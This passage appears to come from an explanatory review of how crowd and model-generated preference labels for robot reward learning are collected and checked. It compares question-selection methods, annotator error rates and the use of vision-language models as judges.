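They tested the three measures on 12 simulated tasks, using five methods of estimating the reward model's uncertainty. A simulated annotator answered eight initial comparisons and 60 more that the software chose, and gave the wrong answer about 5 to 15% of the time. Choosing questions by information gain clearly improved predictions over random choice for three of the methods. For their own method the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable, and for the fifth there was none. The two best methods did no better with entropy or disagreement than with random questions.

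Better predictions didn't lead to noticeably better robots, however. The policies trained on the resulting reward models all performed about equally well.

On the real crowd labels, which came from Uni-RLHF, no method benefited from choosing its questions. Yuan and colleagues' own small test, which collected 100 new crowd labels for each way of choosing, was more encouraging. Averaged over three runs, a one-legged robot scored 63 when questions were chosen by disagreement, 45 when they were chosen by entropy and 43 when they were chosen at random.

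The paper also reports a benefit for a robot in a maze, but two of the three scores match results elsewhere in the paper to two decimal places. Those results come from different experiments with 2,000 labels, so there may have been a copying error.

Yuan and colleagues scored the robot's behaviour, while Zhou and Bıyık tested how well the reward models predicted labels. Until larger tests with real crowds settle the matter, it makes sense to choose some comparisons at random. Random comparisons also give a fairer estimate of the crowd's overall error rate than comparisons chosen for their difficulty.

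### What vision-language models can replace

When instructions are as complete as Uni-RLHF's driving rules, people may not need to give the feedback. A program could apply the rules to the simulator's records, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could try to apply them to video. Such models are best suited to questions with visible, factual answers, such as whether a microwave is open or which delivery spilled less. They can't judge how much a particular user minds a spill.

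Models still need testing on each task. The largest model Li and colleagues tried was nearly always right on the cart task but often wrong on the football task.

A team can check a model with the same kind of known-answer questions it gives to people, and can give the model far more of them. If a model gets 5% of 200 test questions wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Asking the same model three times is less useful than asking three people, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. Swapping the order of the two clips, and discarding the label if the model then prefers the other clip, may help more.

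Some comparisons don't need a judge. Zhou and Bıyık paired successful and failed attempts by physical robot arms and automatically marked the success as better. The recordings came from a collection designed for learning without human supervision, but they could use only three tasks because many of the others had too few recordings or far more failures than successes. When a robot is just starting to learn and every attempt fails, a person or a model still has to judge which failure came closest to success.

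If a model answers the easy comparisons and passes the rest to people, the people's error rate will rise. Suppose annotators are right on 90% of 1,000 comparisons overall, and on 99% of the 700 that a model can handle. They are right on only 69% of the other 300. A project that divides the work this way should measure human accuracy again on the comparisons left to people before deciding how many labels to buy.
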